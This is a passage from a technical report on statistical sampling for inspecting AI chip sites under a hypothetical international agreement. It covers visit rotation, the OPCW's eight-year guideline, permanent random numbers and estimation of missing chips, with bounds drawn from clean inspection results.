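| Medium | 0.04 | 4% | 12% | 18% | 34% |
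| Small | 0.01 | 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% |

Repeating the selection each year helps a great deal at large sites but very little at small ones. A violation at a small site would have to last 69 years for inspectors to have a 50% chance of visiting while it continued, and 299 years for a 95% chance. AI chips typically work for three to six years. If a state empties a small site and uses the chips elsewhere for six years, inspectors have only a 6% chance of visiting the site while the chips still work.

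The formula assumes that any visit reveals the violation. If inspectors who visit notice it only with probability g, the formula should use p × g instead of p. Inspectors visit very large sites every year. If 1,000 of the 100,000 chips at such a site are missing, 100 checks have a 63% chance of detecting the loss. The chance rises to 95% after three years if the chips stay missing and inspectors draw new serial numbers on each visit.

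The results of rotation depend on when the violation starts. The next table is for a large site and assumes the rotation keeps the same order in every cycle.

| Length of violation | Rotation, if it starts at a random time | Rotation, if it starts just after a visit | Fresh draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 2 years | 40% | 0% | 36% |
| 3 years | 60% | 0% | 49% |
| 4 years | 80% | 0% | 59% |
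| 5 years | 100% | 100% | 67% |

Rotation is better against an operator that cannot choose when to cheat, such as one that sells chips when it runs short of money. A government planning to cheat can wait for inspectors to leave, so drawing a new sample each year seems safer for an international agreement.

### Designs in between

The inspectorate can combine the two methods by keeping some of its visits for repeats. Of the three yearly visits to large sites, two could follow a rotation and the third could go to a site drawn from the other 13. Every site would then get a visit at least once every eight years, and a site just visited in the rotation would have an 8% chance of another visit the next year.

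Another option is to raise a site's chance of selection each year until it is visited again. The chance could start at 5.6% in the year after a visit and rise by 5.6 percentage points each year. Over the long run, this would average about three visits a year across the 15 sites.

The inspectorate could also set a maximum gap between visits. Each site would have a 14% chance of a visit each year, and any site not visited for seven years would always be visited in the eighth. This also averages about three visits a year across all sites.

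| Design | Chance of a visit the year after one | Detection of a two-year violation that starts just after a visit | Chance of a ten-year gap with no visit | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation in a fixed order | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5 years |
| Two visits rotate, one is random | 8% | 15% | 0% | 8 years |
| Chance grows each year | 6% | 16% | 2% | 18 years |
| Equal chance with an eight-year limit | 14% | 26% | 0% | 8 years |
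| Fresh draws | 20% | 36% | 11% | None |

The eight-year limit looks like the best compromise, because it guarantees every site a visit and still leaves each one at some risk every year. However, about 35% of the time, a site would go seven years without a visit, and its operator would then know that inspectors were coming in the eighth. The inspectorate could avoid this by giving each site its own secret limit, somewhere between six and ten years. Different limits would also help when the agreement begins. With a single limit, about five of the 15 sites would reach it together in the eighth year, when inspectors have only three visits for them.

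Small and medium sites cannot have the same guarantee. Five of the ten visits each year go to the very large sites, which leaves five for the other 95 facilities. Even if inspectors never visited any of these 95 twice, they would need 19 years to reach them all.

An agreement also has to say which visits lower the chance of another visit in the following years. Only randomly selected visits should count. If visits triggered by alarms also counted, a state could set off a false alarm, host the inspectors with everything in place, and then face a lower chance of a visit for years.

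### The OPCW's eight-year guideline

In October 2011, the OPCW's member states adopted a guideline that limits the time between industry inspections in each state, but not at each plant. According to the OPCW's *Report on the Results of the Implementation of Policy Guidelines* (2022), this gap "should not exceed approximately eight years". A companion guideline sets the yearly target mentioned earlier, of inspecting 50% to 60% of the states with inspectable facilities.

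The OPCW did not fully meet the eight-year guideline in any of the first ten years. From 2016 to 2021, five to eight states exceeded the limit each year, with the most in 2018 and 2021. All eight states over the limit in 2021 had declared only one or two ordinary chemical plants, and two of them had not declared an inspectable plant for some time.

The results for the yearly target are better. The OPCW reported meeting the 50% minimum every year from 2013 to 2021, though its plans for 2021 and 2022 fell short of 60%. But the latest figures count planned inspections, and inspectors carried out only 80 of the 241 planned for 2021 because of the pandemic.

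Random selection is probably why the OPCW missed the eight-year guideline before the pandemic, because it doesn't guarantee that a state will be chosen within any set period. A state with a 20% chance of selection each year has a 17% chance of going eight years without an inspection. A shortage of visits doesn't explain the miss, since the OPCW budgeted 241 inspections a year, about three for each state with something to inspect. The OPCW could reserve a few visits for states near the limit, but a state with a single plant would then know both that inspectors were coming and where they would go.

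The OPCW already reserves some of its visits to ordinary plants for repeats, with 34 planned in 2020, 27 in 2021 and 16 in 2022. Some states had complained about how often inspectors returned to certain plants, so in 2019 the OPCW lowered the chance of selecting a plant again soon after a visit. The number of states due for inspections of ordinary plants had been falling since 2016, but it then rose to 46 in 2020. The change spreads the burden more fairly, but it also makes cheating safer at a plant that inspectors have just visited.

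Repeat inspections will matter more in future because three-quarters of the states have few or no uninspected plants left. Nearly every inspection of an ordinary plant in those states will soon be a return visit.

The guidelines were still in use in 2025, when the OPCW's *Report of the 109th Session of the Executive Council* (2025) recorded that member states had considered the results of the thirteenth year. But the number of inspections has not fully recovered, and the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) called for a return to 241. With fewer inspections, the eight-year guideline becomes harder to meet.

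### When the list changes

Sites open, expand, change owners and replace their chips, but each draw uses the state's list as of a particular day. The OPCW selected plants for its 2022 inspections from declarations as of November 5, 2021. With one draw a year, a plant declared the next day would have no chance of an inspection until January 2023, almost 14 months later.

If the inspectorate drew a year's visits in January, an AI data center that opened in February would have no chance of selection for 11 months. Updating the facility list and drawing a new sample every quarter would cut the wait to about three months. The inspectorate would have to handle the very large sites separately to keep their guaranteed yearly visits. If each instead had a one-in-four chance of selection every quarter, inspectors would miss it in about one year out of three.

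Large AI sites can grow fast enough to make even a quarterly list inaccurate. Epoch AI's estimate for Abilene doubled in about a month, which suggests how quickly this can happen. At Huawei's Horinger site, Epoch AI projects that new chips will increase the total by two-thirds. If one of the invented state's large sites doubled from 20,000 to 40,000 chips just after the freeze, its chance of a visit should rise from 20% to about 39%, but it would stay at 20% until the next update.

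A list of serial numbers goes out of date even at sites that do not grow. If chips last three to six years and operators replace them at a steady rate, a sixth to a third of the serial numbers change every year. In the invented state, that is roughly 170,000 to 330,000 chips a year, or 4% to 8% of the list each quarter. A fast-growing operator would replace a smaller share, because most of its chips would be new, but it would add more chips to the list.

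Replacing chips can also change a site's selection chance without changing its chip count. A site that swapped A100s for the same number of B200s would have nearly eight times its previous computing performance. If the inspectorate measures size by performance, it should update the site's selection chance as soon as the operator reports the swap. It should also trace the old chips to their next declared location, because the operator could use a large replacement as an excuse to send thousands of chips away.

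A longer list can also disrupt regular visits. As the chemical industry grew, the OPCW found that the number of plants handling Schedule 2 chemicals that were due for an inspection but did not get one rose each year. For 2021, its member states approved 49 inspections of these plants instead of 42, and cut inspections of ordinary plants by seven. If an AI agreement promised visits at set intervals under a fixed quota, its members would also have to choose between missing some of those visits and cutting other inspections.

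When a site changes owners, its inspection history should stay with the building. Otherwise, an operator expecting a visit could sell the site to a sister company and present it as new. The new owner's record could still affect the site's risk weight.

### Permanent random numbers

Statistical offices use permanent random numbers to control repeat selections as businesses join and leave their lists. Each business gets a random number between 0 and 1 and keeps it while it stays on the list. A new business gets a new number, and the office deletes a business's number when it closes. Matei and Smith (2022), in *Sample coordination methods and systems for establishment surveys*, credit Brewer and colleagues with introducing the method in 1972.

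Offices use the numbers mainly to control how much successive samples overlap. Keeping the same businesses makes it easier to measure change, while choosing different ones spreads the work of answering questionnaires. Statistics Sweden used permanent numbers to spread this work evenly, according to Ohlsson's *SAMU* (1992). *Recent Experiences in Survey Coordination and Sample Rotation within Monthly Business Establishment Surveys* (Crankshaw, Kujawa and Stamas, 2002) describes how the US Bureau of Labor Statistics used the method when it redesigned its employment surveys.

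An inspectorate could give each of the 15 large sites a number and visit those whose numbers fall in an interval 0.2 wide, which would include three sites on average. Moving the interval each year changes the selection. Here it moves by 0.15:

| Site | Permanent number | Year 1: 0 to 0.20 | Year 2: 0.15 to 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | Visit | No visit |
| B | 0.17 | Visit | Visit |
| C | 0.31 | No visit | Visit |
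| D | 0.58 | No visit | No visit |
| E, which opens in year 2 | 0.22 | Not on the list | Visit |

Site E has the same 20% chance in its first year as the older sites, because its number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Under ordinary rotation, the inspectorate would have to put a new site at the back of the queue, where it would go uninspected for years, or at the front, where the operator would expect a visit.

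How far the interval moves each year determines how many sites get a repeat visit. Moving it by 0.2 produces a rotation, while moving it by 0.15 repeats a quarter of the previous year's sites on average. If the inspectorate picks a new random starting point every year, each site's chance of selection no longer depends on earlier visits, as with fresh draws.

The number of sites in the interval varies, so an inspectorate with exactly three visits would select the first three sites after the starting point, continuing from 0 if it reaches 1. For sites of different sizes, Matei and Smith describe a method that divides each site's number by its intended selection chance and selects the sites with the lowest results. A site with the number 0.30 and a chance of 0.2 scores 1.5, and a site with the number 0.03 and a chance of 0.04 scores 0.75, so the second site is selected before the first. The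 resulting selection chances match the intended ones only approximately.

A site should keep its number through a sale or a change of name. Otherwise, the state could replace an unlucky number by closing the site on paper and reopening it. If a site splits in two, at least one part needs a new number. Suppose the two halves of a large site each have a 10% chance of being inspected in a given year. If they shared a number, inspectors would visit both in 10% of years and neither in the rest. With separate numbers, they would visit at least one half in 19% of years.

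### Keeping the numbers secret

A state that knew its sites' numbers could predict visits for years, whereas a business gains little by knowing its number in a survey. The inspectorate could compute each number when needed from a secret key and the site's identification code, so it would not have to store a list of numbers. It would commit to the key before the first draw and divide it among several officials, as with the secret number in a single draw. The codes should follow a fixed rule, such as the order in which sites joined the list, because an inspectorate that could choose a site's code could also choose its number.

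The inspectorate must also hide how far the interval moves. In the example above, a state that knew the yearly move was 0.15 could work out that site A, which was visited in the first year but not in the second, would not be visited again before the seventh. The inspectorate could prevent this by varying the move in secret, as long as it committed to all the moves in advance.

Keeping the numbers secret delays the proof that the draws were fair. The state can check the draws only after the inspectorate reveals the numbers, and the inspectorate can reveal them only when it is ready to replace them. If it replaced them every five years, the state would wait up to five years to check a selection, compared with one year for a single yearly draw. A verifiable random function could prove one site's number earlier, but would reveal that number while it was still in use.

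An inspectorate that draws a fresh sample each time does not need permanent numbers. It can compute new ticket numbers from a new seed for each draw, and newly listed sites get tickets like any others. Permanent numbers are worth the longer wait only if the inspectorate wants to control how often it returns to the same sites.

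## Estimating how many chips are missing overall

The detection probabilities so far are the chances that inspectors find at least one missing chip. One is enough to show that something is wrong, but governments deciding how to respond will also want to know how many are missing. A technician could have stolen 50 chips, but 50,000 could fill a large secret data center. After ten visits, inspectors may be able to prove that chips are missing and still have almost no idea how many.

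### From the sample to a national total

Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, showed how to estimate a total from a sample in which some units were more likely to be selected than others. For missing chips, their estimator has two steps:

estimated loss at a site = chips at the site × missing chips found / chips checked

estimated national loss = sum, over the visited sites, of (estimated loss at the site / selection chance of the site)

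Each large site in the invented state has a 0.2 chance of selection, so each one inspectors visit gets a weight of five, meaning it represents five large sites. *Design-Based Approach for Analysing Survey Data in Veterinary Research* (Yang and Laven, 2021) explains this kind of weight as the number of animals each sampled animal represents.

| Site | Missing among 100 checked | Estimated loss at the site | Selection chance | Added to the national estimate |
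|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Large | 5 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 5,000 |
| Small | 1 | 10 | 0.01 | 1,000 |

Each missing chip in the sample adds 1,000 to the estimate, wherever inspectors find it, because every chip has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of being checked.

Inspectors visited a tenth of the sites, so they could simply multiply the total loss at those ten sites by ten, but this would ignore the sites' different chances of selection. It would count the loss at the large site as 10,000 chips instead of 5,000, and the loss at the small site as 100 instead of 1,000. Penn State's *Unequal Probability Sampling* gives a similar example, in which a survey of job openings that favors large firms overstates the average number of openings per firm unless it corrects for their higher chance of selection.

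The Horvitz-Thompson estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over all possible draws equals the true total, but it can still be far off in any one year. If the only loss is 1,000 chips at a large site that inspectors visit one year in five, they estimate zero in four of those years and about 5,000 in the other.

The estimate is worse for small sites. If the state empties one small site, the estimate is zero in 99 years out of 100. In the other year, all 100 selected chips are missing, and the inspectorate estimates a loss of 100,000 chips when the true loss is 1,000.

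When weights are this large, statisticians often use a version of the estimator that divides by the sum of the weights in the actual sample, which makes it slightly biased but less variable. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026), a paper on using audits to correct for measurement error, uses this version. In the invented state, the inspectorate would use it to estimate the share of chips missing, then multiply that share by the declared million. But with selection proportional to size, each of the ten visited sites always represents exactly 100,000 chips, so both versions give the same answer. Dividing by the sum of the weights would help only if the inspectorate also used risk weights or minimum selection chances.

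### Two sources of error

The variance of the national estimate has two parts. The between-site part exists because inspectors visit only some sites, and those sites may have lost more or fewer chips than the others. The within-site part exists because inspectors check only some of the chips at each site they visit.

For a group of G equally sized sites, of which inspectors visit v at random:

between-site part = G² × (1 − v / G) × S² / v

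Here S² is the variance of the true losses across the group's sites. For a site with k chips, of which a share d is missing, the variance of the estimated loss from m checks is approximately:

V = k² × (1 − m / k) × d × (1 − d) / m

within-site part = sum, over all sites, of (V / selection chance)

The very large sites have no between-site part, because inspectors visit all of them. For the other sites, it is usually the larger of the two parts. If one large site has lost 1,000 of its 20,000 chips and nothing else is missing, the between-site part is about 4.0 million and the within-site part is about 0.9 million. The standard error is the square root of their sum, about 2,200 chips, which is more than twice the true loss.

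An inspectorate has to estimate both parts from its own results. It can estimate S² from how much the estimated losses differ among the sites it visited. *Inference for two-stage sampling designs* (Chauvet and Vallée, 2018) shows that these differences already include most of the within-site error, because each site's estimate is imprecise. The inspectorate therefore only has to add a small remainder, which it can estimate from the share of chips missing at each visited site. If it visits a very small fraction of the sites, it can leave the remainder out.

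Suppose inspectors visit three large sites and find five, zero and zero missing chips. The estimated losses at these sites are 1,000, 0 and 0 chips, which gives a national estimate of 5,000 for the large sites. The estimated variance is about 21 million, of which 20 million comes from differences between the sites, so the standard error is about 4,600. For a 95% confidence interval, the inspectorate has to multiply this by 4.3 instead of the usual 1.96, because three sites give a poor estimate of S². The interval is 5,000 plus or minus 19,700.

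The lower end of that interval is below zero, although inspectors already know that at least five chips are missing. The upper end is nearly 25,000. The next table shows how the margin would change with more checks or more visits if the estimate stayed at 5,000.

| Inspections of the 15 large sites | What inspectors find | Margin at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Three visits, 100 checks each | 5, 0 and 0 missing | ± 19,700 |
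| Three visits, every chip checked | 1,000, 0 and 0 missing | ± 19,200 |
| Six visits, 100 checks each | 5 missing at two sites, none at four | ± 6,800 |

Checking all 60,000 chips at the three sites hardly narrows the interval, but visiting three more sites reduces the margin by about two-thirds. Chauvet and Vallée prove more generally that even unlimited checks may not bring the estimate close to the true total if the number of sites stays small. Chauvet, Bouriaud and Duong (2026), in *Inference for two-stage sampling in spatial surveys*, find the same pattern in surveys such as forest inventories, where measuring more points in each selected area reduces only the within-area part of the error.

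Even these margins are rough. The interval formula works well when there are many visits and no single site accounts for most of the loss. Chauvet and Vallée warn that their conditions fail for very uneven populations, such as those in surveys of wealth. A state that empties one building of chips creates such a population.

An unbiased estimate of the variance also requires every pair of sites to have some chance of being selected together. The systematic draw by size does not meet this requirement if the inspectorate shuffles only within size groups, because the ninth visit always goes to a medium site and no year's sample can include two small sites. Shuffling the medium and small sites together would solve this.

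### What a clean result can rule out

If inspectors find all 1,000 selected chips in place, the formulas above give an estimate of zero with a margin of error of zero, which is far too small. The inspectorate instead needs an upper bound, which is the largest loss that would still produce a clean result at least one time in 20. It can be 95% confident that the true loss is no larger.

For independent checks, the bound is about three divided by the number of checks. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting operations without complications. A surgeon with no deaths in 300 operations can rule out a death rate above 1%, but not a rate of 0.5%. If 1,000 checks find nothing missing, the bound is 0.3%, or about 3,000 of the invented state's million chips.

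But the inspectorate's checks are not independent, because they come from only ten buildings. Inspectors visit three of the 15 large sites, and there are 455 possible combinations of three. If eight of the 15 were completely empty, inspectors could still pick all three from the seven full ones, which they can do in 35 ways:

- With eight empty sites, the chance of three clean visits is 35/455 = 0.077.
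- With nine empty sites, it is 20/455 = 0.044.

At 95% confidence, inspectors can therefore rule out nine empty sites but not eight. Eight large sites hold 160,000 chips, more than 50 times the statewide bound of 3,000.

The same reasoning gives a bound for each part of the list. In the table, the bound for medium and small sites is approximate and assumes that the inspectorate shuffles them together.

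| Sites | Chips declared | Clean visits | 95% upper bound on missing chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 500,000 | 5 of 5 | about 3,000 |
| Large | 300,000 | 3 of 15 | about 160,000 |
| Medium and small | 200,000 | 2 of 80 | about 155,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 10 of 100 | about 215,000 |

The bound for the whole state is lower than the sum of the other bounds because inspectors would be unlikely to miss large losses in both of the lower groups in the same year. The worst case consistent with a clean result is about six empty large sites and 95,000 chips missing from medium and small ones.

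For the very large sites, 3,000 is a sound bound however the losses are distributed, because inspectors visit all five. For the state as a whole, the inspectorate can honestly report a bound of 215,000. It can report 3,000 only if it also says that this assumes losses are scattered evenly across the state. A state that wants to cheat has every reason to avoid scattering them evenly.

Governments may find a statement about sites more useful than a number of missing chips. After three clean visits with 100 checks each, the inspectorate could say with 95% confidence that no more than eight of the 15 large sites are missing 5% or more of their chips. Animal-disease surveys already set separate targets for the two stages of sampling. A plan in *Chronic wasting disease (CWD) in cervids* for testing deer and related species selects 100 areas and 30 animals in each. If every test is negative, the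 plan can rule out that more than 3% of areas have at least 10% of their animals infected. It also gives an upper limit of 0.1% for the share of all animals infected. This is the rule-of-three limit for 3,000 independent tests, and it would be too low if the infected animals were all in a few areas.

An inspectorate that finds no chips missing should also report how many could still be missing. *Scientific report on the analysis of the 2‐year compulsory intensified monitoring*, on a disease of sheep and goats, gives the example of a survey designed to detect an infection in 10% of animals. If the survey finds no cases, up to 10% could still be infected.

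If inspectors draw a new sample each year and find nothing missing at large sites for five years in a row, they can rule out that three or more of those sites were empty the whole time. This lowers the bound for large sites from 160,000 missing chips to 40,000, but only for losses that lasted all five years.

### Adding assumptions about how losses cluster

The estimates so far are design-based, meaning that chance affects only which chips are sampled, not whether a given chip is missing. A model-based estimate also assumes a pattern in the losses. Yang and Laven advise against this approach for surveys of farm animals, partly because a wrong model can bias the result.

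The bound of 3,000 chips is itself model-based, because it assumes that a chip is no more likely to be missing if its neighbor is. The inspectorate could instead assume some clustering and use the design effect to convert the 1,000 checks into an equivalent, smaller number of independent checks. The table gives the approximate bound after a clean result for different values of r, the within-facility correlation.

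| Assumed r | Equivalent independent checks | 95% upper bound on missing chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.01 | 503 | 6,000 |
| 0.05 | 168 | 18,000 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 140,000 |
| 1 | 10 | 260,000 |

The answer depends almost entirely on the choice of r, and clean results can't show which value is right. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) describes the same limitation in surveys for animal diseases.

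A Bayesian estimate starts with a prior, the probability that the inspectorate gives to a violation before the visits, and updates it with the results. If the prior is q and the visits would detect the violation with probability s, then after a clean result:

probability of a violation = q × (1 − s) / [q × (1 − s) + (1 − q)]

Suppose the inspectorate thinks there is a 10% chance that the state has removed 20,000 chips. If it assumes that the state took 2% of the chips at every site, s, the chance of detecting the removal, is almost 1, and a clean result lowers the 10% nearly to zero. If it assumes that the state emptied one large site, s is 0.2, and a clean result lowers the 10% only to 8.2%.

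Bayesian methods are most useful when there are earlier cases to learn from. Meletis and colleagues, for example, describe models that use past outbreaks to estimate how strongly risk factors are associated with infection. An inspectorate would have few or no past diversions to use, so its prior would mostly reflect the opinions of the people who chose it, and two governments could draw different conclusions from the same clean result. The design-based bound seems better for an official report because neither government has to accept the other's assumptions. Each can still combine the bound with its own intelligence.

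### Targeted visits

Some visits will not be random, and the estimated losses from those visits should count once in the national total rather than being scaled up to represent other sites. Suppose a whistleblower names a large site, and inspectors find 20 of 100 selected chips missing there, an estimated loss of 4,000. Dividing by 0.2, as for a random visit, would give a national loss of 20,000. That would treat the site as representing four others, even though inspectors went there because they expected to find something.

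Treating clean targeted visits as random causes the opposite error. Suppose inspectors visit three suspicious large sites and three others drawn at random from the remaining 12, and all six are clean. If the inspectorate treats all six as random, it will rule out five or more empty sites and set the bound at 80,000 missing chips. But the targeted visits show only that those three sites are in order. The three random visits can't rule out up to six empty sites among the other 12, so the correct bound is 120,000.

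The EPA, the US environmental regulator, warns that no one can accurately quantify confidence in results from samples chosen by judgment. This became a practical problem after the 2001 anthrax attacks, when US officials had to decide whether contaminated buildings were safe. According to PNNL, a US government laboratory, the Government Accountability Office recommended probability-based sampling in 2005, particularly for cases where every sample came back clean.

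The inspectorate can avoid the problem by using risk weights to raise the selection chances of sites it suspects. It still knows each site's chance and can divide the site's estimated loss by it. In the earlier example, a weight of 3 raised a medium site's chance of selection from 4% to 11%. If five of 100 sampled chips are missing there, the estimated loss of 200 chips adds about 1,800 to the national estimate. Dividing by 4% would wrongly add 5,000. Every site needs a chance above zero, or the estimate will leave out any losses at sites that inspectors could never select.

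Inspectors sometimes need to act on a whistleblower's report before the site is drawn at random. The inspectorate should then report that site separately and use only the random visits to estimate losses at the others. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) describes a similar division in US tax audits, where the authorities use a small random sample of taxpayers for national estimates and a scoring system to pick people to audit. The paper explores combining the two tasks in one selection method.

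PNNL has also developed a Bayesian method for combining clean results from targeted and random samples, for example when checking rooms for contamination. The user sets how many times more likely a high-risk spot is to be contaminated than an ordinary one, and PNNL generally recommends a value between 1.5 and 5. If the value is 3, a clean targeted sample counts for about as much as three clean random ones. The method assumes that clean results in high-risk spots make ordinary spots more likely to be clean.

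That assumption is reasonable for anthrax spores, which do not avoid the places people search, but much less reasonable for a government that can take chips from less suspicious sites. An inspectorate should therefore not use this method to reduce the number of random visits.

### Chips that inspectors could not check

Inspectors will sometimes be unable to check every selected chip, because an operator refuses to open a cage or a server is in the middle of a training run. If they check 90 of the 100 selected chips at a large site and find two missing, the estimate depends on how they treat the ten they couldn't check.

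| Treatment of the ten unchecked chips | Share missing | Estimated loss at the site | Added to the national estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as present | 2% | 400 | 2,000 |
| Leave out of the calculation | 2.2% | 444 | 2,222 |
| Count as missing | 12% | 2,400 | 12,000 |

Leaving out the sampled chips that inspectors could not check assumes that those chips are missing at the same rate as the checked ones. An operator that knew this could refuse access to the racks with gaps. Counting the unchecked chips as present would reward refusal even more. Counting them as missing removes the incentive, because refusing to show a chip is then as bad for the operator as not having it.

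That rule can overestimate how many chips are missing if work often prevents checks. If ten sampled chips were in use and couldn't be checked on each of ten visits, and the other 900 were in place, the inspectorate would report 100,000 missing chips in a state that might have lost none. It should report both bounds, zero and 100,000, with the number of unchecked chips and why each one wasn't checked.

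When inspectors decide whether a site has passed, they should count a chip that the operator refuses to show as unaccounted for, as they would a chip in a locked cage. They can leave a chip in use unresolved until the training run saves its progress, but should count it as a refusal if the operator doesn't release it by the agreed deadline.

Refusing access to a whole site has a much larger effect. If the state turns inspectors away from a selected large site, all 20,000 chips there go unchecked, and the upper end of the national estimate rises by 100,000. The inspectorate should keep the refused site in the calculation, just as it keeps a selected site that reports a fire.
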